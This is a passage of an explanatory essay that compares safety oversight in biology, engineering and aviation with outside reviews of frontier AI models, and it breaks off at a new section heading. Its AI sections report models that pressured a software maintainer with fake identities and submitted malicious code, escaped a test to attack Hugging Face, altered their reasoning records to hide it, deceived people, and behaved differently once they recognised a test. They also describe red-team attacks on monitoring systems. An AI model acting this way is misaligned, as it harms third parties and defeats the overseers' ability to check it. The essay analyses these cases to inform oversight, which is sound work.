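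In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel in the health department review the riskiest proposals before funding. The funding agencies decided which proposals to refer to the panel, and they referred only a few. A policy issued in May 2024 extended review to more kinds of research and made researchers and their institutions responsible for first identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

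The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and either seeks one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of achieving one. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Work that only might produce such an outcome can receive funding after a single national board reviews it, normally within 90 days. Each institution that proposes such work also needs its own review body of at least five experts without conflicts of interest. Researchers and institutions that break the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

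Experts still do much of the judging under the new policy, although it looks like a move from peer review to a firm rule. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier policies depended on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one depends on the possible consequences of the research. An experiment has the "potential" for a listed outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This wider definition can cover a new hazard that no list includes, but it relies on reviewers to estimate likelihood, and competent reviewers often disagree about far simpler questions.

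Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter oversight, has said that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's Chinese report on the dispute, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). According to the same report, the government has paused 40 projects since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP for *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that it would prefer investment in safe facilities and training to a ban that could hold back work on preventing and treating disease.

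Having a single board partly resolves Chargaff's objection, because the agency that wants to fund a project no longer conducts the main review. But the process still starts with researchers stating in writing whether their own proposals are risky. The board may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. At that rate, a researcher who filed one false answer a year would have a 68% chance of being audited at least once in four years. An auditor would have to show that the researcher's opinion was dishonest or unreasonable, not just different from the auditor's own, whereas the engineers in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings.

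The ban does not cover laboratories without federal funding, and extending it to them would require a new law. It also exempts purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The Select Agent rules remain in force.

NIH also wants to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes extending the local committees' work to unmodified pathogens and toxins, which would close the main gap in their coverage. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the current and proposed requirements, a single committee member could approve some low-risk experiments, while institutions would have to post every incident report online and use a standard form for minutes. Standard records would make it much easier to measure how far committees differ.

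The comment period for that draft closed on 19 October, and NIH has not issued a final version. Its guidance on the July funding policy was due by 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the previously identified gain-of-function projects as paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

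## Accident investigations in engineering and aviation

San Francisco and Los Angeles have building codes that prescribe how to design for earthquakes, but both cities allow the developer of a very tall building to depart from parts of the code if independent engineers accept the design in a peer review and the city approves it.

### Tall buildings and the earthquake code

The code covers buildings of every height, so some of its requirements do not suit towers. *Alternative Design Procedure (Performance-Based Design) for Seismic Analysis and Design* (2017), a bulletin from the Los Angeles building department (LADBS), warns that these requirements can make a tall building less safe. The code allows certain structural systems only up to a fixed height, for example, and it required some high-rises to have two systems for resisting sideways forces. ENR's *San Francisco Seismic Guidelines Could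 Become a National Model* (2007) reports that a procedure San Francisco approved in June 2007 let engineers use analysis to justify a single system.

San Francisco's *Requirements and Guidelines for the Seismic Design of New Tall Buildings* (2008) apply to buildings over 160 feet. Their legal basis is a clause in the building code that lets officials approve an alternative if it is at least as strong, durable and safe as what the code prescribes. The engineer evaluates the design in three steps:

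- Against the ordinary code. The engineer lists and justifies every exception and follows the code in everything else, which guarantees a minimum strength and stiffness.
- In a moderate earthquake, of a size that has a 50% chance of being exceeded in 30 years. The structure may suffer only minor, repairable damage.
- In a severe earthquake. The engineer simulates how the building responds to at least seven pairs of ground motions, to show that it is very unlikely to collapse.

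Under San Francisco's *AB-082*, the director of the building department chooses the reviewers and approves the scope of their work. The reviewers examine the designer's criteria, methods and assumptions, but usually check only a sample of the calculations. They keep a log of their comments and the designer's replies, then state whether, in their professional opinion, the building is equivalent to one that follows the code. They advise the director, who alone can accept the design and who can refuse the permit.

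Until 2018 the reviewers contracted with the developer, but the department now hires and pays them. It asked to raise the limit on these contracts from $2 million to $9.5 million over nine years (DBI 2022). In Los Angeles the owner still pays, but LADBS's *Structural / Seismic Peer Review Protocol* (2020) restricts the owner's influence. The project team picks reviewers from names the city recommends, no reviewer may be working on another project with a member of the team, and the team and reviewers communicate only through city staff. Panels for buildings of more than 40 storeys must include a university professor.

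No severe earthquake has struck either city since these procedures began, so nobody knows whether the towers are as safe as the reviewers believed. One weakness appeared when San Francisco's 645-foot Millennium Tower sank at least 16 inches and tilted. The city then required panels for new buildings of 240 feet or more to add a specialist in soil and foundations, according to ENR's *San Francisco Issues Rules for High Rise Foundations*. Other cities are still extending the approach. Santa Monica's *Life Safety Peer Review Protocol* (2025) lets some apartment buildings depart from prescriptive safety rules if an independent panel, including a fire protection engineer, verifies that the design is equivalent.

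### The bridge at Florida International University

On 15 March 2018 a 174-foot concrete span of an unfinished footbridge in Miami fell onto a road open to traffic, killing six people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the collapse to calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers. According to the board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), FIGG had underestimated the load on a joint between the bridge's supporting truss and its deck, and overestimated the joint's strength.

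Florida required an independent peer review because the bridge was of a new type. The state's manual required the reviewer to verify the design with different software, not just check the designer's plans. FIGG had intended to use another of its own offices, but the state told it to hire a separate firm. Three firms bid $110,000, $85,000 and $63,000. The most expensive, Louis Berger, then cut its price to $61,000 and its time from ten weeks to seven, but promised the same scope of work. The construction company paid the fee, but FIGG chose the reviewer and negotiated the terms.

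Louis Berger modelled the finished bridge as a whole. It did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction, although the state's design standards required it to examine those stages. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the necessary time and money. Louis Berger still certified that the plans met all state and federal requirements.

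Louis Berger was also not qualified for the job. Florida had turned down its application to review complex concrete bridges in 2013 because its engineers lacked the required experience. The state's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and neither FIGG nor the state checked the underlying records.

Before the collapse, cracks more than 40 times as wide as engineers normally accept had opened at the joint. FIGG responded by having workers tighten steel rods inside the damaged part of the truss, and the span fell during this work. The NTSB concluded that tightening the rods was a change to the design and should have had its own peer review. All the organisations involved knew about the cracks, but none closed the road.

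The investigators recommended that Florida require reviewers to check the forces at every joint and to prove their qualifications before certifying a design. They thought the requirement to check joints might have prevented the collapse. This is plausible, but Louis Berger had already ignored a requirement to analyse the construction stages. A more detailed rule will achieve little unless someone pays for the extra work and the state confirms that the reviewer does it.

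### Oroville Dam

Experts had reviewed Oroville Dam in California, the tallest in the United States, for almost half a century before its main spillway failed on 7 February 2017. Water got through cracks and joints in the concrete chute, lifted a slab and tore out the weak rock underneath. Operators limited the flow down the damaged chute, and the lake rose until it ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. *Final verdict on Oroville Dam* (Kasler and Sabalow, 2018) reported that the hillside below eroded so quickly that the authorities evacuated 188,000 people.

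The California Department of Water Resources, which owns Oroville Dam, inspected it regularly, as did a state and a federal regulator. Outside consultants reviewed it about every five years from 1973, and teams of experts met in 2004, 2009 and 2014 to list the ways it could fail. The Independent Forensic Team's *Oroville Dam Spillway Incident* (2018) explains how they all missed the danger.

Inspectors often looked at the chute from a deck at the top, where they could see only its upper, flatter section. They noticed cracks and large flows from the drains under the slab, but both had been there since the spillway first operated in 1969, and people had come to regard them as normal. The five-year reviewers concentrated on what had changed since the previous review, and sometimes copied descriptions from one report to the next. The Forensic Team found no record that anyone had ever reviewed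 the slab's design, construction and performance in detail.

The 2014 team considered a failure much like the one that happened. It ruled this out as a serious concern because the reservoir would not empty and the department had assured the team that the rock would resist erosion. Geologists had recorded deeply weathered rock by 1962. In 2009 the department assumed three to four feet of loose material when it estimated how much of the hillside could wash away, although a table in the same study listed decomposed and weathered rock up to 36.5 feet deep.

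During the emergency, the department's engineers and geologists checked the old files and recognised the weak rock within days. They advised against using the emergency spillway, but managers who feared flooding the power station overruled them. The hazard was already documented, so the earlier reviewers had mainly needed time to read the original records.

The Independent Forensic Team found that the outside reviews were too narrow and sometimes underfunded, and that probably no true spillway expert had ever played a significant part in them. It did not blame the result on lenient reviewers, even though the department paid for the reviews. The state's dam regulator belonged to the same department as the owner, but does not appear to have treated that owner more leniently than others.

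In January 2018 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) wrote to dam owners about the findings. In 2021 it adopted a rule that requires a comprehensive assessment every ten years and a less detailed inspection halfway between assessments.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had to meet detailed federal rules before it could carry passengers. Two of the aircraft nevertheless crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

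The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that a new airliner complies with its rules, but US law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff. For the 737 MAX, many of the people who did this checking on the FAA's behalf were Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey that a congressional committee later published, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

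An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents for the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, spread information about it over separate documents and did not evaluate it as a complete, integrated function. During development, Boeing increased the maximum that MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's tests with pilots simulated unwanted movement of the tail, but not the failed sensor that could cause it or the alarms that would go off at the same time. When a regulator divides compliance into many findings, it can accept each one and miss a deadly combination.

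Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and to act only once each time it detects a problem. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, banned companies from interfering with them, and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. Congress did not end this delegation. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that ending it would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

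### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, burned on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. The fire climbed the outside of the building through cladding panels that builders had fitted during a recent refurbishment. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic.

English law required the outside walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire" and left the method to the designer. Most designers relied on government guidance on how to comply. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found this guidance unclear. One standard the guidance accepted for panels concerned how fire behaved at the surface, which could reveal little about a flammable core. The inquiry also found that the government department responsible knew of the risks by 2016 and did not act.

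The approval process did not make up for the weak guidance. Manufacturers misled the market about how their products had performed in fire tests, and the bodies that issued product certificates depended on manufacturers for both information and fees. The project's fire consultants wrote that the refurbishment would not worsen external fire spread, subject to confirmation in a later version of their report, which they never produced. The local council's surveyor, who was overworked and undertrained, approved the project anyway. Councils in England competed with private inspectors for developers' fees, so both had a reason to advise customers helpfully rather than enforce the rules strictly, and at Grenfell the council also owned the building.

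In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. A ban suits this hazard because experts already understood it and an inspector can check what a panel is made of. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a national regulator to oversee building work on high-rise housing in England, so developers of these buildings can no longer choose who checks them. The inquiry also asked for an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should be allowed to approve building work.

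### Competence, scope and independence

The investigators found three kinds of error in these cases. An overseer may know too little, may not examine the part that fails, or may depend on the people whose work they are examining.

| | Competence | Scope | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami bridge | Reviewer lacked the state's qualification | Joints and construction stages left out | Designer hired the reviewer and negotiated the fee |
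| Oroville | No spillway expert with a significant role | Focus on recent changes and on failures that would empty the lake | Owner paid, and supplied the mistaken geology |
| 737 MAX | Wrong assumptions about how pilots would react | No evaluation of MCAS as a whole | Boeing employed many of the checkers |
| Grenfell | Overworked, poorly trained surveyor | Weak test for the panels, and no final fire report | Customers paid inspectors and certifiers |

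The limited scope of the reviews was probably their most serious flaw at the bridge and the dam. In Miami the reviewer's engineer knew enough to suggest analysing the joints, so a better-qualified engineer with the same budget might also have missed the error. At Oroville, more independent consultants would still have failed if they had looked only for recent changes. The peer reviewers at Fukushima were similarly not asked about tsunamis.

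But weak independence often leads to a narrow scope, because whoever pays for a review usually decides how much it covers. FIGG needed a certificate, and a thorough review would have taken more of its time without making the certificate more useful. Even without paying for the review, a public authority can limit the payer's control by approving the scope and minimum hours before the work starts. San Francisco already approves the scope.

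Lack of independence was a more direct problem in the 737 MAX and Grenfell cases, where checkers had employers or customers to please. Even there, independence alone would not have been enough. An FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing could not have judged the stronger version of MCAS without knowing that it existed.

### The errors nobody investigates

Investigators rarely see the errors that reviewers or rules caught in time. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 unusual bridges have a fatal design error, and reviewers catch 45 of them. The other five bridges collapse, and investigators find that the review failed in each case. If the reviewers had caught only five errors, 45 bridges would have collapsed, but each accident report would have read much the same. Accident reports therefore cannot show whether peer review catches 10% of errors or 90%, or whether it catches more than rules do.

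Investigations also cannot easily show which faults in an organisation matter most. The Independent Forensic Team described many of the California department's shortcomings, including its heavy reliance on regulators, as common among large dam owners. Most of those owners have not had a spillway fail, so these shortcomings alone do not predict a disaster. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a crack or an old geological report look like a clearer warning than it did at the time.

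The comment logs from tall-building reviews could supply part of the missing evidence. They record what reviewers questioned before construction and how the designer responded, and San Francisco keeps its reviewers' documents. Researchers could count the serious flaws that reviewers found in hundreds of designs, though they would still have to estimate how many of those flaws would have caused a collapse.

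## What outside reviews of frontier AI have found

Rival developers, independent specialists and a government institute have reviewed frontier AI models and published much of what they found. Unlike accident reports, these publications also describe faults that had not yet harmed anyone, but they do not show how many faults the reviewers missed.

### Rivals testing each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results that August. The models had already been released, and each company switched off some of its outer safeguards to keep them from interrupting the other's tests.

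Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in simulated situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. All the models except o3 were to some degree too eager to agree with users. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were good at following the right instruction when instructions conflicted, but easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking their rules. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

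Each company reported strengths as well as faults in the other's models, so neither used the exercise simply as an attack. But each had a reason to be lenient, because it knew the other was reviewing its models at the same time. Each had also built its tests while developing its own models, so a rival's model might do badly on them only because it hadn't been trained for similar cases. And because the models were already on sale, the results came too late to affect their release.

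The two companies also came close to a formal agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says they reached the contracts stage before dropping the deal. In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs a third developer, suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some people think this unlikely because competition is so fierce. Trade secrets were a similar obstacle for the oil companies after Deepwater Horizon.

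### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best-known independent reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company presents evidence and arguments about how dangerous its models are. This is close to what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission means by peer review, because METR judges whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusion.

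| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full drafts, plus further evidence on request | Agreed with the level of risk, but questioned some of the evidence |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | Risk low, but the model may have recognised some tests |
| May 2026 | AI automating research | Non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
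| October 2026 | Misalignment | The internal risk report only | Risk probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| November 2026 | AI automating research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Risk low, but a warning threshold may already have been crossed |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without the passages it planned to redact before publication. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR judged the redactions justified on balance, but acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

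In March 2026 Anthropic revised its report on Claude Opus 4.6 during the review, and METR (2026) reviewed both versions. METR's harsher May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research. METR (2026) covered Anthropic's planned changes to the text in an updated review. Although rewriting an argument does not make a model safer, it can show the company which evidence it still lacks.

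The August 2026 report was much longer, at 186 pages. One of its main subjects was misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument has roughly four steps:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. The faults Anthropic knows about are unlikely to cause much harm.
3. A severe fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
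4. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from faults that appear only in certain situations.

Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low, having previously called it very low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the same rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on the safeguards or on how Anthropic had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

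METR's agreement therefore offers only limited reassurance. If a model is safe only because it cannot yet do much harm, its safety is no evidence that its successor will be safe. The report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its review fourteen weeks later, on 20 October.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

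### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR had much better access for the two documents it published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

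METR's main public measure was an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. METR used it to estimate that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period from March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. This could mean that the index had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

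METR combined these figures with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which fairly summarizes the central estimate but leaves out most of the uncertainty.

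A doubling matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

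METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Readers who saw only the public sentence would have thought Anthropic was safely below it. The review also said that the August report had understated the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

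Anthropic had already told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced the wording, but Anthropic was already moving toward that conclusion.

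The November assessment is also the best evidence that inside access can change a reviewer's mind. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores for released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

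### Attacks on the companies' monitoring

METR has also tested safeguards directly. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor the AI agents working inside the company, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In October, METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not checked this.

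These exercises probably improved safety more than the reviews of written arguments did, because each vulnerability they found was specific enough for the company to fix. They cannot show that the monitoring now works, since another three weeks of testing might find more vulnerabilities.

In a wider pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined the risk of agents operating outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions.

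### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, employs specialists who test frontier models. It therefore combines technical knowledge with a public mandate, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does in auditing. The institute advises and publishes but, unlike the accounting board, cannot impose penalties.

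In July 2026 the Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The Institute says its investigation found no evidence of real harm.

The Institute then replayed the situation under different conditions, as it describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, but when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A reviewer who only asked the model about right and wrong would therefore have learned little about what it would do.

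In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Neither investigation was fully independent, because the Institute was examining an accident in its own test and Anthropic was examining its own product. The incident also shows that reviewing a frontier model can itself be dangerous, since testing an AI agent, unlike checking the drawings of a pressure vessel, may require letting it act.

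In December 2026, the Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error had given them extra access at the start. But the network had no deliberately planted weakness, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was only $168. The Institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

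### Whether an outside review has delayed a release

None of these reviews is known to have delayed a release. Most could not have, because they examined models already in use or reports about such models. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, when the companies could still have changed their plans, but it had no power to make either company wait.

The clearest case of a company holding back a model for safety reasons came from internal tests. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the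 model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Unlike outside reviewers, OpenAI's staff could test the model while it was still in development, and they reported to managers who could stop the release. The decision not to release it was costly, so it is evidence that internal review can work. But one refusal does not show how often the company released a model despite similar results, and outsiders cannot check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that its predecessor failed.

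Outside pressure may still have played some part. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The Information reported that by September OpenAI was rethinking its approach to safety in response to fears among its employees and others. A reviewer without legal power can add to such pressure by publishing, but the effect depends on who is paying attention at the time.

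### Access and redaction

*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, September 2026) said that evaluators had worked with frontier developers on a "limited, precarious and often remote basis". METR's November assessment was a large improvement, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

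METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it concealed, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

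Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is serious, since helping every developer speed up could increase the danger. But a company hiding something embarrassing would give the same reason, and the public cannot tell the two cases apart. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let someone other than METR and Anthropic compare the evidence with the conclusions.

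Some redactions matter less. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR employee Sato listed the redactions, which included details of a checklist and some long extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of them had affected the conclusions. He also defended OpenAI's right to review the text on the grounds that METR had not meant the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That defence weakens as companies and governments begin to treat such evaluations as oversight.

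Reviewers with good access to documents can still examine the wrong thing. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that developers often run models internally without the safeguards they use in public versions. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, he says that the tests companies publish before a release may therefore not represent how the models have been used. The reviewer of the Miami bridge modelled the finished structure and left out the construction stages, and an evaluator who tests only the public version of a model may similarly miss the riskiest period.

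### Ties between evaluators and developers

METR takes no money from frontier developers, so it does not depend on clients' fees as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It does depend on developers for access to their models, which they also let it use for free. METR noted that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

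Critics are more concerned about personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. His best evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to stop reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

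Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too closely tied to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. During the Anthropic assessment, one METR team member was discussing a job at the company and received an offer. The team member declined the offer, which METR disclosed, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the team member's work.

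A separate complaint is that many evaluators belong to the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its supporters regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity. Any bias from that belief should lead evaluators to overstate the danger, whereas friendships at a developer should lead them to understate it. The two biases need not cancel out, because a group with shared assumptions could thoroughly examine the risks it has long worried about and overlook others.

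Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judging its models. METR's record partly supports this defence. It rejected Anthropic's argument in May and said in November that Anthropic had understated its progress, and a captured reviewer would probably have done neither. But METR has usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and nobody outside this small field has had the same evidence to check that judgement.

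Closer access could make the problem worse. In October 2026, six METR staff began to receive almost the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this kind of arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The American nuclear regulator also stations inspectors at plants, but a public authority pays them and backs their findings.

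### Too few reviewers

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's article that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understand. He also thinks evaluators need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. METR's fifteen or so interviews were a start, but two and a half full-time reviewers could not provide an expert for every role at a company of Anthropic's size.

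AI models might eventually do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's August report already included Claude's review of the report's misalignment argument. But the TASTE comparison of safety proposals found that models have been poor judges of such work. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to read the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack as "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents had tried to hide what they had done by altering records of their reasoning, so the investigators could not simply trust those records either.

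### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a boiler, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, another nonprofit, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that the models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer do so visibly, which makes the problem harder to detect.

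Anthropic listed as a limitation of its August report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The Institute met the same difficulty when it replayed its July incident with newer Claude models. The models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested.

Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the runs it identifies as real use and 2% of those it identifies as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will see attacks in 11% of runs. If its successor behaves identically but recognises 90% of the tests, that rate will fall to 3.8%. This is a drop of almost two-thirds, although the successor is no safer in real use.

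Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reading random conversations does not let evaluators anticipate new problems. Sampling would still help check whether a test resembles real use. Steinhardt admits that the field does not know how to solve the underlying problem.

### Tests that go out of date

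METR measures a model's abilities by giving it some tasks that it can do and others that it cannot. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could no longer measure its abilities very precisely. By November, METR was warning that the benchmarks in its Anthropic assessment were also becoming too easy.

The Institute's simulated networks became too easy almost as fast. No model had beaten even its small, weakly defended network until April 2026, and by December two models were beating the hardest one every time. Evaluators can build harder tests, but each takes expert work and may be useful for less than a year. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators despite such doubts about the science. More reviewers would help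 keep the tests current, but they would need to see unreleased models early enough to know what the next tests should measure.

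## What the law requires of frontier AI developers

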